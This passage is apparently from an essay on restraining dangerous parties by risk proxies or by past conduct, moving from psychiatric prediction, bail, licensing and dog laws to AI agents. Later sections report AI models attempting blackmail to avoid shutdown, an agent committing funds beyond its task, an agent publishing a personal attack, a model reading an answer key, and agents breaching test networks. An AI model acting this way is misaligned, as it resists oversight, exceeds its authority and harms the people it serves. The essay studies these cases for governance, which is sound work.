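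The state had considered these patients among its most dangerous and had confined them for 14 years on average. A court had forced the transfers, so doctors could not pick only those who seemed safest. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, researchers at New York's mental health department, followed the group for four and a half years. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* reports that only 20% assaulted anyone in that time, even counting attacks that caused no injury. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (Steadman and Keveles, 1972) reports that only 3% were in prison or a secure hospital after four years.

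At that point, however, about half were still in civil hospitals, and only 27% were living in the community. The results are therefore better evidence of how patients behaved under lower security than of how they behaved when free. Many patients were also middle-aged, and people tend to become less violent with age. New York had held them as a class without reassessing each patient's risk, so the results are stronger evidence against that policy than against any particular method of prediction.

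Steadman and Cocozza also looked for facts that would have identified the dangerous patients. Of 98 who had returned to the community, 14 were later violent. The best predictor combined age with criminal record. Among the 36 patients who were under 50 and had more serious records, 11 were violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. Detaining all 36 would have stopped most of the violent patients but confined 25 people who were not violent. Predicting that no one would be violent would have been wrong 14 times, while the rule based on age and record would have been wrong 28 times. This count treats a missed attack and a needless detention as equally bad, which the researchers doubted the public would accept. They also tested the rule on the same patients they had used to find it, which tends to make a rule look more accurate than it is.

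In another study, researchers tested psychiatrists' forecasts about individual defendants who were unfit to stand trial. Two court-appointed psychiatrists had assessed each defendant. Over three years, 14% of the released defendants whom the psychiatrists had called dangerous were arrested for a violent crime (13 of 96), compared with 16% of those they had called not dangerous (11 of 70). The groups were small and some violence does not lead to arrest, but hospital records did not show a statistically significant difference either.

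Other groups of released patients have been more violent. In a Swedish study of 6,520 psychiatric patients discharged between 1973 and 2009, 40% were later convicted of a violent offence, according to *Does compulsory community treatment for discharged forensic hospital patients work?* In a more recent Swedish group, 10.9% committed a violent offence within two years. Part of the difference may be due to how long researchers followed the patients.

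### Violence-risk tools

Many institutions now use structured tools to support or replace a psychiatrist's judgement. A typical tool assigns points for facts such as previous violence, age and drug use, and the total determines the person's risk category. Fazel and Wolf (2018), in *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, counted more than 200 such tools for violence alone.

In 2012 Seena Fazel, a psychiatrist at Oxford, and colleagues combined the results of 73 samples involving 24,827 people. Of the people the violence tools rated above low risk, a median of 41% went on to offend violently. Of those rated low risk, a median of 91% did not. The tools were therefore better at identifying people whom an institution could safely release than people it needed to detain. The 91% is high partly because most people in these samples did not offend violently, whatever their score. Fazel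 and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

Pistone (2012), in *A Critical Review of Research Methods*, argued that psychologists would predict violence better if they considered personality traits alongside risk assessment tools. More than a decade after Fazel's review, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, wrote that the extent and quality of the evidence on these tools was still uncertain in the secure hospitals that routinely use them.

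### Chicago's list of likely victims

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people thought to be at high risk of gun violence. The model counted each person's links to murder victims through shared arrests. A link was direct if police had once arrested the person together with someone who was later murdered, and indirect if it went through one other person. The model estimated the risk of being killed and did not separate likely victims from likely attackers.

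Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the list for RAND, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The police would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers compared the listed people with 17,754 unlisted people who also had links to murder victims. They gave more weight to the unlisted people who most resembled the listed people in age, criminal record, risk score and other respects.

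People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. Murders in the city were already falling before the list came out, and they fell further afterward. Only 3 of the 405 people murdered in the following year were on the list. The model had identified people in much more danger than residents without a criminal record, 0.003% of whom died by homicide that year, but the rate among people on the list was still only 0.7%.

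Listed people were also 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, although this estimate rests on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that after shootings they had searched the list for suspects, though it was a forecast of who might be killed. The extra arrests may mean that police solved more cases, but the researchers could not rule out that the programme had provoked violence. Shooting dates were missing for four of the nine arrests.

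The list did little to prevent violence partly because nobody had decided what officers should do with it. Commanders received almost no guidance, and most districts just told officers to contact the people named. More than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at police performance meetings did not mention the list. The study therefore cannot show whether a better plan would have saved lives. The Chicago Police Department (2016) replied that RAND had not evaluated the model's accuracy, and that the version then in use was more than three times as accurate as the one in the study.

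A sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, ran a similar programme for people it called prolific offenders. According to slides from the National Academies, these people received a letter and a visit, and on average little further police action. However, a local newspaper reported cases of intimidation and harassment.

### Bail and the selective-labels problem

The evidence for prediction is stronger in bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City arrest records to predict which defendants would miss court. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were rearrested. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, using the model could have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more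 people, or cut the number in jail by 42% without increasing missed court dates.

These figures come from a simulation, which had to deal with the selective-labels problem. A "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as whether a defendant came to court. Courts can record it only for people whom judges release. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with similar records, jails 40 who seem hostile and releases 60, of whom 12 miss court. A model trained on the records will learn that such defendants have a 20% risk. The 40 in jail might have had the same risk or a 50% risk, but nobody can tell which from the records.

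The problem also makes caution look better than it is. Steadman described a defendant in Albany, New York, whom a judge reluctantly released because prosecutors could not find the witnesses. Within a month, police arrested him for a fatal stabbing. After this and three other cases, a local newspaper questioned the competence of the state's psychiatrists. Wrongly detaining someone gives newspapers no such story, because no event reveals the mistake. An institution can therefore detain many harmless people for years and see only the mistakes it made by releasing someone.

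Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who had received similar mixes of cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know what happened to all 90 defendants the lenient judge released, so they can use the model to choose the 10 riskiest to jail and count how many of the other 80 missed court. They can then compare that count with the one for the strict judge's 80 without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. Using this method, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing about half as many people.

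The comparison cannot show how defendants whom even the most lenient judges always jail would behave if released. The headline estimates of 24.7% and 42% also depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records, although the researchers tested how sensitive the results were to it.

A good model may also achieve less once people use it. Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail cases in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of their overrides were no better than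 random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so forbidding all overrides would have made those judges' decisions worse.

Part of an algorithm's influence may come from the advice attached to its forecast. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* describes research by the economist Alex Albright on the difference between a score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court, and a recommendation, which adds advice on what the judge should do about it. Chicago's commanders had the score without the recommendation.

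### New drivers

Graduated driver licensing restricts people who have done nothing wrong, using age and inexperience to estimate their risk of a crash. A new driver usually begins with a permit that requires an experienced adult in the car. An intermediate licence then allows driving alone, but often bans late-night trips or limits the number of young passengers. Drivers get a full licence after a set period, or when they reach a certain age.

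In 2011 Kelly Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of these schemes for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Crash rates among young drivers fell wherever researchers had measured them. The median first-year fall in crashes per 16-year-old in the population was 15.5% for all crashes and 21% for crashes that caused injury. Some of this benefit came from teenagers driving less, so the lower rates do not show that they had become safer drivers.

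The schemes may also delay some crashes. Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall compared US states between 1986 and 2007 and found that stronger schemes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. One possible reason is that some teenagers wait until 18, when most states no longer apply the restrictions, and then start driving with less supervised practice.

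Selective labels matter less in graduated driver licensing because restricted drivers are still on the road. Authorities can count crashes at each stage of the scheme and compare places with different rules. They can therefore tell whether a midnight driving restriction reduces crashes overall, even though they cannot know which teenagers would have driven safely at that hour.

### Dogs

A dog cannot be guilty of a crime, so the law restrains the dog and holds its owner responsible. Breed bans use a dog's type as a proxy for danger, while dangerous-dog orders depend on a particular dog's behaviour, usually a bite or an attack. In England, for example, magistrates can order an owner to keep a dangerous dog under control or have it destroyed.

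The law can also apply to a dog's behaviour before it bites anyone. In the UK, a dog counts as dangerously out of control if there are reasonable grounds to fear that it will injure someone, whether or not it does, according to the Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act*. A dog that charges at a child and stops short could meet this test.

In 2010 Denmark banned the breeding, import and new ownership of 13 dog breeds. Most existing owners could keep their dogs but had to muzzle and leash them in public. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,622 bites treated at a hospital in Odense between 2002 and mid-2015. The average fell from about 103 bites every six months to 87, a drop of 15%. But most of the drop was in private places, where the muzzle rule did not apply.

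A simple comparison like this can mistake an existing trend for an effect of the law. The researchers therefore projected the earlier trend past 2010 and compared it with the actual numbers. They found no statistically significant effect in private or public places. For private places, they estimated a 7.5% fall, but the data were consistent with anything from a 49% fall to a 56% rise, a range too wide to show that the ban did nothing. The study also had no comparison region, and five years may be too short to judge the law, since most of the banned dogs would be gone only once they died.

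The study suggests why a breed ban might have little effect. About seven in ten bites happened in private places, and popular breeds cause most bites because there are more of them. Denmark's list of banned breeds also left out German shepherds, although some studies had found that they account for a larger share of bites than of dogs.

In Manitoba, Canada, by contrast, hospital admissions for dog bites fell from 3.47 to 2.84 per 100,000 people a year in places that banned pit bulls. Winnipeg's admission rate was 29% higher than that of Brandon, a city without a ban, before Winnipeg's ban and 10% higher afterwards. Among people under 20, Winnipeg's rate after the ban was lower than Brandon's. Unlike the Danish study, this comparison has a control area, but it depends on only two cities. The Manitoba figures also cover only bites that led to a hospital stay, while the Danish figures cover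 every emergency visit, so a ban could in principle reduce severe injuries without much changing the total.

Researchers also disagree about whether a dog's breed predicts its risk of biting. Nilson and colleagues cited studies in which pit-bull types were overrepresented among dogs that bite. According to the University of Calgary (2021), Calgary's records showed that pit-bull types were no more likely to bite and seriously injure people than other types, including toy dogs.

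When the UK government decided to restrict the XL Bully, a large type of bulldog, it estimated that the country had about 10,000. Owners registered more than 50,000. The Animal Sentience Committee, which advises the government on animal welfare, criticised the decision because nobody had reliable figures on bites by breed. Police expected kennel and veterinary bills of more than £25 million in one financial year. Recorded deaths from dog attacks fell from 15 in 2023 to 8 by mid-November 2024. But a vet quoted in *XL bully ban repeats past failures, says leading vet* (Vet Times) objected that the count depended on the dates of inquests.

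Critics of breed bans usually want the law to focus on owners and individual dogs. Lisa Sparkes, a criminologist at Bangor University, favours rules on irresponsible ownership, training and socialisation (Mansfield, 2026, *Targeting XL Bully won’t solve dog aggression, new study warns*). Wyker and Gupta (2024) note in *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* that at least a dozen Missouri towns have repealed their breed laws since 2018. But weak evidence for breed bans does not show that dangerous-dog orders work better. An order issued only after a bite does not protect the first victim. In 2023, police in England and Wales recorded 30,539 offences in which dogs injured a person or an assistance dog, according to *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*.

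### Why some proxy rules worked better

Driver licensing has the best record of these rules in practice, and the bail model did well in simulation. The Chicago list brought no measurable protection, and the evidence on breed bans is mixed. The accuracy of the forecasts explains only part of the difference, because the burden of the restriction also matters. Nobody claims to know which 16-year-old will crash, but a night-time curfew for a few months is a small burden on each of them. Saunders and colleagues made the same point about policing: false positives matter much more when the response is invasive than when it is harmless and inexpensive.

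Whether a restraint addresses the way the harm happens also matters. Young drivers crash more often at night and with friends in the car, so licensing rules limit those trips. Denmark required muzzles in public, although most dog bites happened elsewhere, and a visit from a Chicago police officer did not obviously protect anyone from being shot.

The forecast must also be relevant to the officials' decision. Kleinberg's model predicted missed court dates, which New York judges were supposed to consider when setting bail. Chicago police looked for killers using a model that predicted who would be killed.

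New drivers can leave the restricted group by gaining experience or growing older, but an XL Bully stays restricted however well it behaves, and the Baxstrom patients were confined for an average of 14 years before a court intervened. When a rule gives those it restricts no way to leave the restricted group, the harm from false positives keeps growing, and officials have little chance to discover the errors.

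AI agents differ from all these cases in ways that could make prediction easier or harder. A model does not mature during a restriction, as a teenager might, and one update can change how every copy behaves. But a developer can give a paused agent the same task in a closed environment and see what it does, which no court can do with a defendant. Such tests would supply some of the missing outcomes, provided the agent behaves in them as it would have in real use.

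## Which of these legal principles fit AI systems

There are several reasons to restrain a party only after harmful conduct, and only some of them require that party to be a person. Respect for the power to choose otherwise matters little if an AI system has no interests of its own. Fair warning, reliable evidence and limits on official power also protect the people who use and run AI systems, so they apply whatever the system is. Deterrence depends on whether an agent changes its behaviour when it faces a penalty, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems do.

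### Testing each reason on an AI agent

Ashworth and Zedner object to detaining someone on a forecast because that person may still decide to obey the law. Similarly, an AI agent given the same task twice may open a forbidden file in one run and not in the other. But stopping the agent beforehand wrongs it only if it has an interest in acting. The objection applies much more directly to users, because measures such as OpenAI's extra refusals for flagged accounts can restrict people who would never have misused the answers.

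Fair warning matters to operators for a similar reason, since a company that has built a service on a model can lose it over an unannounced limit. Unclear limits also make conduct hard to judge. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks the sponsorship went beyond the task, but admits that the usual legal language about an agent's authority could support either conclusion. A spending limit in the original instructions would have settled whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

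*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues for deterring AI agents directly. Agents already respond to obstacles by working around slow hardware and missing software. A competent agent, conscious or not, should therefore also respond to penalties, and avoid an act if the penalty would set back its goal by more than the act would advance it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib built an online simulation that lets readers change the legal penalties and see how language models respond. This provides some evidence for their view, although a model may respond differently in a long task where it must judge for itself whether it would be caught. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives and enforcement will work well on agents that act at superhuman speed and make decisions people cannot interpret.

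A threat can also backfire. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, and an agent can hide a violation to escape a penalty instead of behaving better. Developers need threats less than courts do, because they can retrain an agent or take away its access. Deterrence is a stronger reason for penalising companies than AI systems, because companies have money to lose. Bernard Montel, an executive at the security firm Tenable, argues in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026) that developers and deployers would quickly treat guardrails as a core requirement if the law held them strictly liable for losses.

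The argument from evidence carries over almost unchanged, because a mistaken finding harms customers even if the restrained model loses nothing.

A conduct requirement also stops officials from locking up people merely because they dislike them. The people who publish and rely on AI software need similar protection, though the software itself does not. If a government could withdraw any model it called dangerous, it could withdraw one for giving unwelcome answers about an election. Operators face a similar problem if a developer can cut off a competitor's access without having to identify anything the competitor did.

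### Duties without a guilty mind

The claim that an AI system can have a guilty mind is controversial. O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law can impose duties on AI agents anyway. They would make agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. The law already separates the two, since young children have rights but few duties. They compare an agent to a knife that can detect when someone is about to use it for murder and can retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to retract its blade.

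O'Keefe and colleagues mainly want to prevent what they call AI henchmen, agents that obey the law only when breaking it would do too much harm to the person they act for. They would require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government, where legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. They regard the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law as the most important for agents to obey, and do not insist that agents obey every law. They cite corporate law as a precedent, since American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes and courts can dissolve a corporation that keeps breaking the law.

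*Law-Following AI* suggests several ways to judge an agent's state of mind. A court could presume that an agent knows any information someone has put into it, or infer what it intended from its instructions and training. Investigators could read the reasoning the agent wrote while working, or study the model's internal workings. The law could also drop the mental element and have courts ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

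Dropping the mental element makes sense when deciding whether to restrain an AI system, because a developer can pause an agent that is sending false invoices without first deciding whether it is culpable. Evidence of something like intent still helps the developer choose a fix. An agent that misread an address needs a different fix from one whose written reasoning describes a plan to get around a block.

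Critics say that giving duties to machines lets their makers avoid responsibility. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would still have to ensure that their agents follow the law. If agents had no duties, a company could replace an employee who must obey the law with a system that doesn't have to. In practice, the agent's duty would work as a design standard, and people would be responsible for failures to meet it.

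A duty to obey the law would still not cover some harmful behaviour. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, separates criminal acts from unlawful ones, such as breaches of privacy rules, and from deviant ones, which depart from expected behaviour without breaking a formal rule. If two agents jointly distort prices in an online market, their conduct may be deviant even if no law forbids it.

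### Tracing blame to people

Under current law an AI system is property, so nobody can sue it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, and the developer can argue that it made a general-purpose tool.

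Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine how the system pursues goals (in place of intent), how it predicts results (in place of foresight) and what safeguards it has (in place of reasonable care). The court would then map how each person and system contributed to the harm, and divide the blame among the developer, the companies that adapted or deployed the model, and the user. Roman law offers a precedent for holding one party liable for the acts of another that has no legal standing. A slave could not be sued, but the master was liable for business the slave did with a fund the master had provided, usually up to the value of the fund.

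This method is better for deciding who should pay than whether a system may keep running. A court might put most of the blame on one user even though the model would do the same thing for the next user. Arbel and colleagues add that the responsible people may be bankrupt or abroad, and that they cannot watch every decision an agent makes. They compare a law that applies only to humans to one that could punish Wal-Mart for a murderous employee but not the employee. The comparison is imperfect because a company can switch off its own agent, while an employer can only dismiss a dangerous worker.

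Montel objects to the word "rogue" because it makes an engineering failure sound like a rebellion that nobody could have prevented. He told TechRadar that an agent that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing what its developers optimised it to do, but in a way they didn't anticipate. He would hold the deploying business responsible for the permissions it grants, and the developer responsible if a limit it promised fails because of a defect in the model.

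As Yao notes, California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence, so companies there cannot easily shift legal blame by describing an agent as a decision-maker. Arbel and colleagues argue that describing agents this way predicts their behaviour better than calling them mere software, even if they have no inner life. An investigator can report that an agent chose to get around a block and still hold the company responsible for making that possible.

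### If AI systems have interests

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that AI safety and AI welfare may be in tension, because standard safety measures could wrong a system that has moral standing. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reports that this literature counts confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as harms to welfare unless something justifies them. Moral standing would not clearly favour basing restrictions on either predicted risk or demonstrated conduct. Acting only on conduct would spare many harmless systems from confinement, but someone would have to monitor all of them closely enough to notice a violation.

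Nobody has settled whether current models have interests. Some researchers think they could be sentient or have a kind of agency that matters morally, while others think consciousness probably requires a living organism. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) advises companies to prepare for both the risk of protecting systems that have no moral standing and the risk of neglecting systems that do. Experts also disagree about whether protecting AI welfare conflicts with safety. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), one view was that the two are likely to conflict, and another was that contract and property rights for AI systems could serve both.

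One reply to Long, Sebo and Sims is that moral standing would not rule out restraint, since courts allow quarantine of people, who have full moral standing. But if an AI system had moral standing, requirements such as a time limit and the mildest effective measure would be owed to the system as well as to its users. A pause might also harm an AI system less than detention harms a person, because a developer can save an agent's state and resume it later without shortening its life. Permanent deletion would be much harder to defend on that basis.

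How people treat a model may affect safety even if the model has no moral standing. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) study "functional welfare", their term for behaviour that resembles signs of doing well or badly and varies with how well the model represents itself as meeting its goals. When they repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, it showed more frustration on several measures and broke more rules. Its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training on the model's own narrated solutions lowered the frustration. These results are preliminary, come from one model, and involve rejected answers rather than blocked actions, but they raise the possibility that an approval system that keeps refusing an agent could make violations more likely.

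It is also unclear which entity would have the interests. In an interview with Long, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez discusses whether a conscious AI would be the underlying model, a single chat session or one pass of computation through the network. The answer would affect which restraints are serious. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because a model that expects to be shut down may act dangerously to prevent it. Arbel and colleagues point out that preserving the weights will not reduce that danger if the goals belong to a particular conversation or group of agents instead.

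### The product recall as a model

Product recalls raise few questions about minds or blame. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify owners and repair the cars for free. Regulators can also order a recall without waiting for someone to be hurt or proving that the manufacturer was careless.

A recall of driverless cars shows how this can work for AI. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision and moved the car when the car should have stayed still. Only one car had dragged anybody, but Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because the same fault could recur in the others.

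In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that regulators could establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. This rule suits AI models, since developers can often count how often a model misbehaves before they understand why.

The comparison with product recalls works less well where there is no agreed standard of proper performance. A brake that fails is defective, but it is harder to say whether an agent that took an unexpected route to its goal has a defect or was just given poor instructions. A model that is good at finding security flaws is working as intended, so its high capability is not a defect. Licensing is a better legal comparison for capability thresholds, because it restricts products such as explosives on the grounds that they are dangerous even when they work properly. Recalls also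 depend on reaching every copy. A developer can replace a model on its own servers in one step, but it cannot recover weights that other people have downloaded.

### Which entity the record belongs to

A criminal record follows one person with one body. To illustrate how hard it is to keep such a record for AI, Arbel and colleagues describe a fictional household that asks an assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the new set-up has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the copy that approved the connection.

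The article separates two tasks. "Thin" identification links each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification works out which AI systems share a lasting set of goals, so that a penalty can affect the ones that caused the harm. The article illustrates why the second task matters with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one is also useless.

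The second case may be plausible. Cassel and colleagues cite METR's finding that some agents in the Hugging Face breach risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. It is unclear whether these agents were helping others or treating the whole group as a single self. If they treated the group as a single self, threatening to stop any one agent would deter them very little.

However, restraint does not have to deter anyone. To prevent a repeat, investigators mainly need to know which part of the arrangement would cause the same harm again. The answer can vary, as a case described by Yao shows. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The operator had reportedly let the agent find bugs, submit code, respond to other people and write blog posts, with few instructions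 and no review before publication.

Stopping the running instance would prevent further posts immediately. But the operator could start another copy within minutes, and a copy given the same instructions might well do the same thing. If the agent kept notes between sessions, investigators would want to save them as evidence and keep them out of the new copy.

The developer could decide whether to restrain the model version by replaying the rejection many times in a closed environment. Suppose the model published an attack in one run out of 50 with this operator's instructions, but in only one out of 10,000 with ordinary ones. The instructions would then account for most of the risk, and the developer would struggle to justify taking the model away from everyone. If the rate were one in 50 with both kinds of instructions, the fault would be in the model, and the developer would need to restrict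 it for every operator that lets it publish freely.

The known facts point most strongly to the deployment, because the operator let the agent publish without approval. Requiring a person to check each post would prevent this kind of harm and still let the agent fix code. Restricting all of the operator's agents would make sense if the operator had ignored a warning or given other agents the same freedom. Operators are also the easiest of these targets to keep a record on, because they are people or companies that remain when the software changes and can dispute the findings. The proportionate response would therefore be to stop the instance, remove its permission to publish, and test the version before restricting other customers.

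If every update cleared an AI system's record, a developer could erase a violation with a trivial change, but if the record were permanent, the developer would gain nothing from a real repair. A reasonable compromise is to keep a violation on the record until the developer has recreated the conditions that led to it and shown that the new version does not repeat it. A good record should not carry over automatically, because an update can introduce new faults.

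### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, analyses what happens when people can discard a bad record. In its model, many players meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate both do better than two who cheat, but each can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see each name's record of behaviour, but any player can take a new name for free.

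If players trust newcomers, a cheater can return under a new name and lose nothing. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they establish a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that when there are many players and they occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this one.

The dues have to be high enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Suppose a trusted player earns 10 units a week and can gain an extra 50 by cheating once. If a cheater can return the next day as a trusted newcomer, cheating is profitable. If newcomers earn nothing for their first six weeks, a cheater who starts again loses 60 units, which is more than the 50 gained. But every honest newcomer also loses 60 units without having done anything wrong.

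AI systems and their operators can take on new identities in many ways. A banned operator can open another account, a developer can release a slightly altered model under a different title, and an agent can create other agents that have no history. Anyone who relies on records then has to be wary of every unfamiliar agent, perhaps by limiting its permissions during a trial period. Such limits would restrict agents based on a proxy, since being new is not misconduct. Unless identities lasted, a rule meant to act only on conduct would therefore burden harmless newcomers.

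A trial period might also deter AI agents less than it deters people, because an agent that can complete six weeks of routine work in an afternoon loses little by starting again. To deter cheating, the trial would have to put at risk something the operator cannot recover through speed, such as a deposit or several weeks of full access. Testing new agents can still reveal dangerous ones, even if it does not deter cheating.

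Friedman and Resnick considered two other remedies. The first, an entry fee, would let players trust newcomers, but it would keep out honest people who expected to earn little. The second is a free pseudonym that its holder cannot replace. A trusted body would issue only one to each person, using encryption so that nobody could connect the name with its owner. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator, who could otherwise get a new one with every copy.

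Arbel and colleagues would instead create a new kind of company called an A-corp. Identifiable humans would own it, AI systems would run it, and it could act legally only by using a unique digital certificate. Because the company would hold the money and computing power its agents needed, the AI managers would have reason to give control only to agents that shared their goals. A court could penalise the company by taking some of those resources. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime. Giving AI systems control of property is also a drastic way to obtain a lasting record. Verifying human operators' identities would be simpler, but would not show which of an operator's many agents had caused the trouble.

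## Restraining AI agents on risk proxies

A new AI agent has no record of conduct, so whoever decides what it may do has to rely on features they can measure in advance. Developers and operators mainly use five: the computing power used to train the model, its measured abilities, the tools and data the agent can reach, how it is used, and traits of the account or person using it. Some of these are much more directly related to potential harm than others. Training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model could do, whereas a list of the passwords an agent holds shows which systems it could damage.

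### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common estimate for language models is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a model cannot lower it by deliberately underperforming.

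Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold usually have to assess and report risks, and rarely have to shut the models down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and European Union laws, depends on legal compute thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

The argument for using training compute as a risk proxy is that models trained with more of it are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. But capability also depends on how people run a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that letting agents use more compute during a test changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. An operator could therefore get more capability from a model below the training-compute threshold by paying for longer runs.

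Other developers also catch up quickly. AISI found that two open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A compute rule that doesn't also cover such models delays wide access to a given ability by months at most.

A model's training compute is the same whether its safeguards are on or off. It is therefore a weak ground for restricting any particular agent, though it is useful for choosing which models to test.

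### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's framework, updated in 2025, has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

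OpenAI restrained Astra in August 2026 because, given early results, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had not established that Astra had done so. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. The company introduced isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

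Louisiana made a similar demand of Terry Foucha when it required him to prove that he was not dangerous. The demand is easier to defend in Astra's case, because the immediate burden was a delay to the developer's own work. The tests are also better at ruling out an ability than at confirming it. OpenAI says its routine evaluations measure proxies for risk, and accepts that a high score does not establish that a model has crossed a threshold. It also treats the result of one round of testing as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, because the same model may later do more with better tools or prompts.

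AISI's hardest test of hacking ability, Zero Energy, is an example of such evidence. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network's internal traffic was encrypted or signed, its computers had automated protection, and administrators had a dedicated workstation. AISI did not plant a way in. Each model started without login details and had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password.

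AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but the difference from Sol is too large to be luck. The agents received only a goal and invented new techniques to reach it, which closely resembles the second route to OpenAI's Critical level.

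The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one of Windows' main password protections was off for technical reasons, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the models can attack a defended network, but much weaker evidence of how often the public versions would do so.

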